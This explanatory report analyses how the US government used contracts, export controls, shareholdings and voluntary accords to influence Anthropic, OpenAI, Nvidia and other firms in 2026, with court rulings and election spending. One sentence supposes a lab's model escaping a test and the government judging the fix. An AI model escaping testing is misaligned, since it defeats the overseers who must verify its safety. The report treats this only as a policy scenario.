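Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memo had listed the company's hostility "through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The government had also denied Anthropic a chance to respond before penalising it. But Lin rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she said repeatedly that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

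The D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic does so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had no reason to doubt that the company meant well, but wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

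The two laws' wording explains much of the disagreement, and the appeals court majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. But the majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, under the same First Amendment that applied in California. The courts may have differed partly because they were reviewing different acts. Lin reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts as orders, along with the ban on all business, while the appeals court reviewed only the formal decision under Section 4713.

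The judges also differed in how far they would defer to the military. In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin acknowledged that the government deserves deference on national security, but she would not accept a security claim with so little support.

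The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could try to designate OpenAI or Google on the same grounds, at least if their refusals interfered with military work. Anthropic makes this argument in asking the full court to rehear the case. It says the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

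Anthropic filed that request on 13 October. On 18 November the administration urged the court to deny it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In California the government had appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Lin has since made her order permanent, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in that case as of the autumn.

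For now, civilian agencies may use Claude, and Pentagon contractors may use it outside their work for the department. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that a single government win was enough to expose contractors to legal risk.

That is a real penalty, but much smaller than the one Hegseth threatened. The Washington designation had been in force since March, yet Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half between the second and third quarters. The earlier argument that Anthropic escaped the designation by suing and winning needs correcting after September, because it escaped only the part that could have ruined it.

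Hegseth's ultimatum also failed at its original purpose, which was to get Anthropic to sign a contract without the two limits. More than eight months later, the company was still fighting him in court.

### Who should decide what the army may do

The administration's case starts from democracy. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts limit what those forces may do, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful military use of AI is in effect adding a law of its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

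The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The argument was therefore about who would judge the difficult cases. Suppose a ship faces fifty drones at once and its crew lets software choose which to shoot first. Some would call that a fully autonomous weapon, and others an ordinary air defence system with a faster computer. The Pentagon thought its commanders and lawyers should decide, because they answer to elected leaders and know what the ship is facing.

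A supplier's conditions could also slow an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. A commander under attack can't wait for an executive's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but the Pentagon could reasonably wonder whether it would object next time.

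This is more worrying with AI than with most equipment, such as missiles, because an AI lab shapes its model's values and judgement in training. Buyers can test the model, but nobody can fully inspect what it has learned. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier taking on vital military work while keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

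This argument is persuasive as a reason to buy AI from another company, but much less so as a reason to stop a shipbuilder from using Claude for payroll. By August, the government had stopped defending that part of Hegseth's order.

The word "lawful" also leaves a lot undecided. Executive branch lawyers usually make the first judgement about what is legal, sometimes in secret, and a court may not review it for years. Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that some dangerous uses might be lawful. Congress could ban those uses, or it could forbid suppliers from imposing their own bans on the military. Either law would have more democratic legitimacy than a contract written by Anthropic or an ultimatum from Hegseth.

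### The June export order

The Commerce Department had much more success. Its order of 12 June barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic thought the order was unjustified, but it obeyed and switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department's power to control exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's rules cover technology as well as physical goods, and they have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. This would explain how an export order could apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office.

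This order was harder to resist than Hegseth's. Wilfully breaking export rules can lead to 20 years in prison. Congress has also exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down officials' badly reasoned decisions. Lin relied on that law for much of her ruling against the Pentagon. Anthropic could still have raised a constitutional claim against Commerce, but it would have been asking a judge to restore foreigners' access to technology that the government had restricted on security grounds.

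Anthropic also had less to lose by obeying than it would have had in February. It lost some weeks of sales from two models that had been available for only three days, and it could hope to get them back. In the Pentagon dispute, it was defending limits that it said were part of the reason the company existed. Giving them up would have damaged its reputation with staff and customers who had chosen it partly because of those principles. A firm may be more willing to obey an order that loses it money than one that loses it less money but requires it to abandon its principles.

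The shutdown also put some pressure on the Commerce Department. An order aimed at foreigners had cut off Americans too, and customers abroad had learned that the US government could switch off a service they used. Access came back in stages over the following weeks. Anthropic reportedly agreed in return to let officials see future models. If it did, the government used the ban to win a concession that would continue after the ban ended.

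The concession mattered because, on one account, Trump had only invited such access ten days earlier.

### Asking before ordering

Accounts conflict on whether Trump's executive order of 2 June makes early access voluntary. If it does, a firm could decline and release its model anyway.

A company would have reasons not to refuse a government's request for early access to a model. The same government buys AI, controls exports and decides whether to exempt imported chips from tariffs. After 12 June, every lab also knew that a new model could disappear from the market within days of release. The company's lawyers would consider all of this even if the official making the request didn't mention it.

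OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had reasons to cooperate, since it sells to the Pentagon and wants Washington's help with permits and electricity. The government also asked only for a delay, which is far easier to accept than a permanent limit on what a product can do.

The episode is weak evidence of coercion, however. In Dahl's sense, the government had power over OpenAI only if the company would otherwise have released the model sooner. But a firm may agree to wait because it has doubts about safety or wants officials to share the blame if something goes wrong, and its cooperation would look the same from outside. A refusal followed by a penalty would be much stronger evidence, which is why the dispute with Anthropic is useful.

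Requests have an advantage over orders for officials because they rarely end up in court. Lin could examine Hegseth's posts, Michael's memo and Michael's emails with Amodei, but a phone call asking a company to wait may leave no record. Informal pressure can still be illegal. Lin cited a 2024 Supreme Court decision in favour of the National Rifle Association, in which the court held that officials may not suppress speech by pressuring businesses that deal with the speaker. But a court can only rule on such pressure if someone sues, and a firm that has just agreed to a government request has little reason to.

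A request is weak because competitors can ignore it. If OpenAI waits a month and another lab does not, OpenAI loses customers without making anyone much safer. Voluntary arrangements therefore work best when every leading firm joins, as six companies did with the White House accord in September. They are least effective when a firm believes it will lose the lead by waiting. Officials would then have to issue a command like the one in June, but an export control might not fit the problem if the model's danger did not come from foreign users.

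### When a rival will supply instead

Hegseth was right when he told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon could choose from many other vendors. Within hours of the designation, Altman announced that OpenAI would supply AI to classified military networks, and the Pentagon also planned to let Musk's Grok onto them, AP reported.

OpenAI's deal seemed odd at the time because Altman said it contained the same two restrictions the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. Yet the agreement reportedly allowed any lawful purpose. Both could be true if the contract permits all lawful uses and records the Pentagon's view that existing law or policy already prohibits mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would then keep the right to interpret those limits. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater".

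A refusal is much less effective when a rival is willing to do the work. Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon could still build them with another company's model. The refusal mainly preserved Anthropic's control over its own conduct, which may matter a great deal to its staff. It also drew public attention to the issue, but it gave the company little power over military policy.

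The same competition weakened the government's legal argument. Section 3252 allows a designation only when milder measures are not reasonably available, and buying from OpenAI was an obvious milder measure. The Pentagon had less need to punish Anthropic if it could replace Claude, and Lin took this as a sign that Hegseth wanted to make an example of the company. That aim could still have been rational, because punishing one supplier publicly warns others against setting conditions.

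Many people in the industry understood it that way. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to win its business. So did several technology trade associations, whose members feared similar treatment. But a formal agreement among the labs to refuse the Pentagon's terms could break competition law, and each lab would be tempted to abandon the agreement first and take the contract.

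A firm is in a stronger position while it has something its rivals can't match. In April, weeks after Trump had said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, the company's executives were discussing Mythos with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model. The agency is part of the Defense Department, whose designation of Anthropic under Section 4713 was still in force. The Pentagon had plenty of substitutes for an AI assistant, but apparently no other supplier's model could yet find the software weaknesses that Mythos could.

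## Does a public shareholding bring control or revenue?

A government can own part of a company as well as buy from it and tell it what to do. In Trump's second term the United States has acquired stakes in dozens of businesses, and both Trump and some of his opponents have suggested doing the same with AI firms. Supporters hope such stakes will give the government both a say in what the companies do and a share of the money they make, but so far the American government has usually got only one of these.

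### What an owner gets

An ordinary share usually comes with a vote, part of any profit the company pays out as dividends, and the right to sell it. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. Ten per cent of the votes can bring real influence, often including a seat on the board, if thousands of small investors hold the rest, but very little if a founder holds more than half.

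A golden share gives a government control through a veto over named decisions, but it may pay nothing and have no resale value. A revenue levy brings in a percentage of a company's sales without giving the government a vote or anything it could sell later.

A levy on sales can also take more than a company's entire profit. Suppose a chip maker sells $1 billion of chips and makes a $100 million profit. An owner of 10 per cent could receive at most $10 million. A 15 per cent levy would take $150 million, so the company would lose $50 million and probably stop selling the chips. Nvidia could afford such a levy only because its profit margins are unusually high.

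### Intel, US Steel and the China levy

The government's largest holding is in Intel, an American chip maker that had struggled for years. In August 2025 Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Later that month Intel agreed to give the government 9.9 per cent of its shares.

The government got 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion. The market price was $24.80, so the government had a paper gain of $1.9 billion on the first day (Fortune, 2025). It paid with money it had already promised Intel, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. Congress had meant that money as grants. Intel's existing shareholders bore the cost, because each of them now owned a smaller part of the company.

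By 24 April 2026 the US government's stake in Intel was worth about $36 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). The gain of roughly $27 billion, or about $80 per American, was only on paper. Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024, so the government can get money out only by selling, and The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* reported that the government had announced no plan to sell.

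The US government's stake in Intel gave it hardly any formal control. Intel described the stake in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions, so its shares are nearly equivalent to non-voting shares, which is what Fortune called them.

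Yet the administration had shown a good deal of power over Intel before it owned any shares. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes papers for Intel's board that emerged in a shareholder lawsuit. In them, a Commerce Department lawyer is reported to have told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also recorded advice that "rejection will have consequences", and that the board should consider what a friendly administration could do for Intel, "including with customers".

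Trump gives a friendlier account of the deal, in which he suggested the stake to Tan and Tan agreed. The full notes of the board's meetings are still secret at Intel's request, so the directors' discussion may have been less one-sided than the papers prepared for them. But the papers suggest that the government got its shares by using leverage it already had, including grants it had not yet paid.

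The US government's share in US Steel gave it control but no income. In June 2025 Trump let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy US Steel on condition that the government received a golden share, which lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or moving production abroad. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after the administration reportedly threatened to use its veto.

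A golden share in an AI firm could give the government a veto over the release of very dangerous models or the sale of the firm to foreigners. It would work best for decisions that officials can identify in advance, and those are easier to identify for a steelworks than for a lab whose products change every few months. The share would also only let the government block actions, so a president could use it to keep Anthropic from releasing a model but not to make Anthropic build a better one.

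The levy on chip sales has been the least reliable arrangement. In August 2025 AMD, like Nvidia, accepted a 15 per cent levy on certain sales to China in return for export licences. The levy was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In December Trump announced that the government would take a 25 per cent share of sales to China of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. The administration then imposed this charge as an import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

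The government earns this money only while the companies can sell to China, which gives officials a financial reason to approve sales they might otherwise block on security grounds. The income can also stop. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026).

### Should the referee own a team?

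The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has counted 41 companies in which the government acquired stakes during Trump's second term. The table shows some of them, as listed in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, and holders of preferred stock usually receive dividends before ordinary shareholders do.

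| Company | Business | What the government got |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | chips | roughly 10% of the shares |
| GlobalFoundries | chips | roughly 2% of the shares |
| MP Materials | rare-earth magnets | $400 million of preferred stock, plus warrants |
| Lithium Americas | lithium | warrants for 5%, in return for later loan payments |
| Trilogy Metals | mineral exploration | 10%, under a $35.6 million agreement |
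| US Steel | steel | a golden share |

Most of these stakes are small. A February report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, put the government's total commitment at about $10 billion, most of it for Intel.

The best argument for public stakes is that taxpayers should share the gains when they pay for the risks. If Intel had received the same money as a grant, taxpayers would have got no part of the $27 billion profit. But Intel's success is weak evidence that governments choose investments well or that shareholdings are a reliable source of revenue. The Next Web calls the profit accidental, because Trump took the shares out of dislike for giving money away and had no plan to build up the industry.

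CSIS thinks government stakes could also make shortages of important metals and computer parts less likely. China dominates the production of rare-earth magnets, which go into missiles and electric motors, and private investors may abandon an American producer if Chinese prices fall. The Defense Department can keep such a producer in business by buying shares, but it could also do so with a loan or a long-term order, so the need for magnets doesn't by itself show that the government needs shares.

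Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that a government is supposed to be a neutral referee but now has a personal interest in the teams. If Intel and a competitor both apply for a permit or a military contract, an official who favours Intel also raises the value of a public investment that the president likes to boast about. This worry has a concrete basis in Intel's board papers, which suggest that the administration could help "with customers".

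DeHaven also complains that Congress never voted for the portfolio. The government bought shares in hundreds of banks during the 2008 financial crisis under a law Congress had passed for the purpose. Such a law can settle who manages the shares, when they must be sold and where the money goes. Without one, a president could threaten to sell a stake in a company that displeased him, or keep a bad investment because selling would be embarrassing. Democrats in Congress have asked for documents about several of the deals, and DeHaven expects them to investigate further when they take control in January 2027.

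### What 5 per cent of an AI firm would be worth

None of the companies that CBS News lists is a frontier AI firm. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would own 5 per cent of each leading AI developer. Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50 per cent, and Trump has said the government may take a stake in OpenAI. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among policies for governments to consider if AI disrupts the economy quickly, but it presented them as ideas for discussion.

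The difference between 5 and 50 per cent matters for control as well as money. With 5 per cent, a fund could complain at shareholders' meetings but would almost never decide a vote. With half the shares, it could block most decisions at an ordinary company. But at Anthropic the founders could still outvote the fund, and at OpenAI a non-profit foundation appoints the directors. For the public to run either firm, Congress would have to change those arrangements as well as transfer the shares.

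Five per cent of OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion at the company's last completed valuation of $852 billion, or about $125 for each of the roughly 341 million people in the United States. The table adds OpenAI's two largest independent American rivals, using Anthropic's market value of $1.63 trillion on 3 December and SpaceX's $1.77 trillion at its June offer price. It assumes the fund pays out 4 per cent of its value each year.

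| What the fund owns | Value | Per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $213 billion | $625 | $25 |
| 5% of six firms worth $16 trillion together | $800 billion | $2,350 | $94 |
| 50% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $2.1 trillion | $6,200 | $250 |

An $800 billion fund would have to include companies that earn most of their money outside frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are together worth about $4.25 trillion, so the other three firms would need to average $3.9 trillion each, slightly more than Nvidia was worth in late November. Even then, $94 a year would not replace anyone's wages. Alaska, which invests part of its oil income in a state fund, paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025.

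The payments would also be hard to make while OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money. A fund could raise cash by selling some of its shares each year, but it would keep its value only if the remaining shares rose by at least 4 per cent a year. If AI stocks halved, the payments would halve too, probably at a time when many people were losing their jobs.

Either taxpayers or existing shareholders would also have to bear the cost of a public stake. If the government bought 5 per cent of OpenAI at the market price, taxpayers would spend $42.6 billion and gain only if the price later rose. If OpenAI issued the shares for nothing, its existing owners would each lose one-twentieth of what they held. They might accept that loss if it made voters less eager to tax or restrict the company, but $5 a year would give few voters much reason to defend it.

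Raising the profits tax would be simpler than taking a stake. The federal government already takes 21 per cent of most companies' taxable profits. If an AI firm earned $20 billion, it would pay $4.2 billion in tax and have $15.8 billion left. An owner of 5 per cent would get at most $790 million, about 4 per cent of the original profit, and only if the firm paid out everything it had left. Over the long run, a 5 per cent stake is therefore worth about as much to the public as raising the firms' tax rate from 21 to 25 per cent. Likewise, a 50 per cent stake is like a tax rate of about 60 per cent.

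Shares have two advantages over a tax. They are worth something while a firm is still losing money, and moving profits to a low-tax country doesn't reduce the public's portion of the firm's total value. But a tax applies to every profitable company, including future ones, so it gives officials no reason to prefer OpenAI to a new competitor. Once the firms are reliably profitable, a tax is the better choice for a government that wants revenue and doesn't want to run a lab.

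### How Nvidia got its chief executive back

The government owned no part of Nvidia in November 2026, yet senior officials helped decide who would run it. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), Jensen Huang, who had led the company for 33 years, resigned on 12 November after news reports of extramarital affairs. The coverage described one with an Nvidia executive who reported to him and another with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom American officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and was under criminal investigation for possible smuggling. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Jensen Huang has said he did not believe she was a Chinese agent.

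At first Trump seemed willing to let Jensen Huang go, and suggested Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, as a replacement. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did "not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Three days later Trump publicly urged the company to take him back.

The effort to bring Huang back took one weekend. On Saturday 21 November, Attorney General Todd Blanche told Trump and Vice President JD Vance that Huang was not a target of any Justice Department investigation, according to *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Mint. Vance spoke to Huang and worked with the board. The directors questioned Huang for hours on Sunday, and Nvidia announced his return before the stock market opened on Monday.

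Nvidia's shares had fallen by roughly 30 per cent since he resigned, and they rose by more than 30 per cent that day. The rise did not quite recover the loss, because a share that falls from $100 to $70 and then gains 30 per cent is worth $91.

Some of the government's role is undisputed. Nvidia said in its announcement that the board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and that this input had made the board confident Huang posed no security risk. The White House communications director told Newsweek that Trump was "totally involved" (Mollman, 2026, *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. He also said Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

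It is less certain that Trump changed the directors' minds. He told CNBC that he "convinced them", but he had an obvious reason to claim credit, since the market was soaring that day. The news site Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that he had phoned into the board meeting. Trump told the Wall Street Journal that he had talked to the board "in numerous ways" and "through representatives", so it is unclear who said what.

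*Trump wanted Jensen Huang back at Nvidia*, a New York Times account by Haberman, Swan and Barnes, says it is "not clear" how much pressure Trump needed to apply. Nvidia's directors have not explained their decision beyond the company's statement. They had their own good reasons to reconsider, since shareholders had lost a huge amount of money in less than two weeks and Silicon Valley executives, including Musk, supported Huang.

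The government may have influenced the board mainly through what it knew. Directors who rehired Huang would have looked foolish, or worse, if prosecutors had charged him a month later. Haberman and colleagues report that Vance assured the board that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and that he was not facing criminal charges. Nobody outside the government could have said either with the same authority, and a board given those assurances might change its mind without any threat. Primack nevertheless thinks Trump bullied the directors. No public evidence of this is yet as direct as Intel's board papers, though senators have talked of making Nvidia's directors testify.

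### Who was afraid of whom

The same events also show Nvidia's structural power. For more than a year Trump had told people privately that the economy's health depended on Nvidia, and Haberman and colleagues report that his wish to bring Huang back grew as he watched the market fall. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) also attributes the intervention to economic fear. Trump said he would have had less success with the board a week and a half earlier, because "the climate became more and more right as the company stock began to tumble". The falling price put pressure on both the directors and Trump.

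The president got what he wanted from Nvidia, but investors had helped shape his aims. A fall in the share price had, in effect, made him much keener to settle a national security question in the company's favour. He acted while the Justice Department was still investigating two of Nvidia's customers and before Nvidia had finished its own inquiry into Huang.

Nvidia has this protection on its own because investors see no easy substitute for it, whereas other labs could take over most of Anthropic's work when the Pentagon punished it. Even Nvidia's influence does not reach the whole government. On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling chips to Megaspeed. Republican and Democratic senators questioned him harshly at the December hearing, where he admitted that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China. One analyst told CBS News afterwards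 that the senators were raising doubts about how long Huang would keep his job (*5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*).

Trump also had money at stake. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock* (2026) reports that his accounts held between $13 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, up from at most $1.3 million a year earlier. The range is wide because officials disclose their holdings in broad bands instead of exact amounts. EconoTimes' *Disclosure Review Suggests Trump Held Up to $62 Million in Nvidia Stock* (2026) cites a Washington Post estimate of $13 million to $62 million for the end of August. CBS News calculated that his holding gained between $1.3 million and $14.8 million on the day Huang returned.

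The White House says outside managers run the portfolio and that Trump has no influence over it. Business Today's *Trump accounts made 103 Nvidia stock trades worth up to $97.5 million* (2026) reports that CNBC counted 103 trades in Nvidia stock but found no evidence that he had directed them. Even the highest estimate is about 1 per cent of his fortune, which Forbes puts at more than $6 billion, and he had political reasons to want the market to recover. But he presumably knew that he owned the stock. Most federal officials would break the law by acting on a matter that affects their own investments, but the president is exempt.

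The US government may next take a stake in Nvidia. Trump told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" one but worried about accusations of insider trading. The concern is reasonable, since the government knows before anyone else whether it will allow a large sale of chips to China. A day later he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". At the start of December, Semafor reported that White House officials took the idea seriously, though nobody had yet raised it with the company.

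Taking a stake in Nvidia would be much harder than the Intel deal. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026) points out that Nvidia has received no comparable grants that the government could convert into shares. Nvidia was worth more than $3.7 trillion in late November, so a 10 per cent stake would cost about $370 billion, roughly 40 times what the government paid for its Intel stake. A 1 per cent stake would be more realistic, but it would add almost nothing to Trump's existing influence over Nvidia. It would mainly give the Treasury a direct financial interest in Nvidia's share price.

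## Who writes the rules for frontier firms

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on how frontier AI firms must build or test their models. The firms had to obey a few state laws, along with general laws on matters such as exports and consumer protection. Six companies had also made voluntary promises at the White House. A government that can enforce any rule gains little from that power if the firms write the rules.

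### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. On 3 December the White House set dates for several of the accord's promises (CNA, 2026).

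| What each firm promised | Date set on 3 December | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor its models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure they do not break into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How safe is safe enough |
| Give an internal team the job of checking these controls and fixing faults | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
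| Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who the auditor is and how it tests |
| Have an independent committee of the board oversee all this | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What the committee must do about bad news, beyond seeing that someone fixes the fault |
| Meet the other firms regularly to agree standards | None | The standards themselves |

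The accord also mentions that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A firm that missed a date would be embarrassed and might lose some goodwill with a president who controls contracts and export licences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can sue companies that deceive their customers, so a firm that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord could also face a case, though nobody has tested this.

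The promise of an outside auditor could matter most, because the labs now do much of their own safety testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each firm can therefore choose its own auditor, and might prefer a lenient one. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but federal law governs those audits and a public board inspects the auditors, while the accord's auditors have no such oversight.

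The promise to agree on standards leaves the six firms to work out the details, which could get them into trouble with competition law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the firms' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Standards written by six large companies may also suit those companies better than anyone else. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

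The firms are openly writing many of their own rules, but it is less clear that they forced this on the government. Trump wanted the industry to police itself, and President Biden had also relied on voluntary promises in 2023. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, whereas Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". At least one signatory wanted stricter rules than the White House did.

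### The officials who watch the firms

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

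The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The report should therefore arrive in mid-February 2027. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. They asked the president's science advisers for a separate study of risks, including cyberattacks, biological dangers and the control of models. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government about hacks and other incidents.

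Congress has given the Force no power to make rules or fine anyone. Its leaders nevertheless warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated". The warning has some weight because of the members' other jobs, since Ferguson's agency can issue subpoenas and Michael's department buys AI. (The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force is a separate body that deals with foreign interference and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).)

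If a lab reports that one of its models has escaped a test, someone in government has to judge whether the lab has fixed the problem. That job would naturally fall to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a testing centre in the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned a few months later. As of 8 November, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

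Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money or let political aides soften its findings. Outsiders cannot tell which while the centre publishes nothing. The administration's framework for reviewing new models is also unpublished. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to release it so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

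Although a weak inspector is what one would expect in an industry that had captured its regulator, it is hard to blame the centre's weakness on OpenAI, which had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI gave up little by asking, and passing a government test would reassure its customers.

### What the industry spent

Lobbying is the most familiar way to influence rules. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent about $1.8 million on lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic about $0.7 million, while Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million. OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals have probably risen since.

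They put far more into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Two rival networks stood out. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state ones, while Public First wants stricter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First's main committee. The results below are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which appeared before two of Leading the Future's races had a declared winner.

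| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost his primary, a more direct contest, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. The $15 million spent on that primary was 50% more than the testing centre's yearly budget.

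Neither side could rely on money to win. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future's backers spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Public opinion probably mattered more. Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

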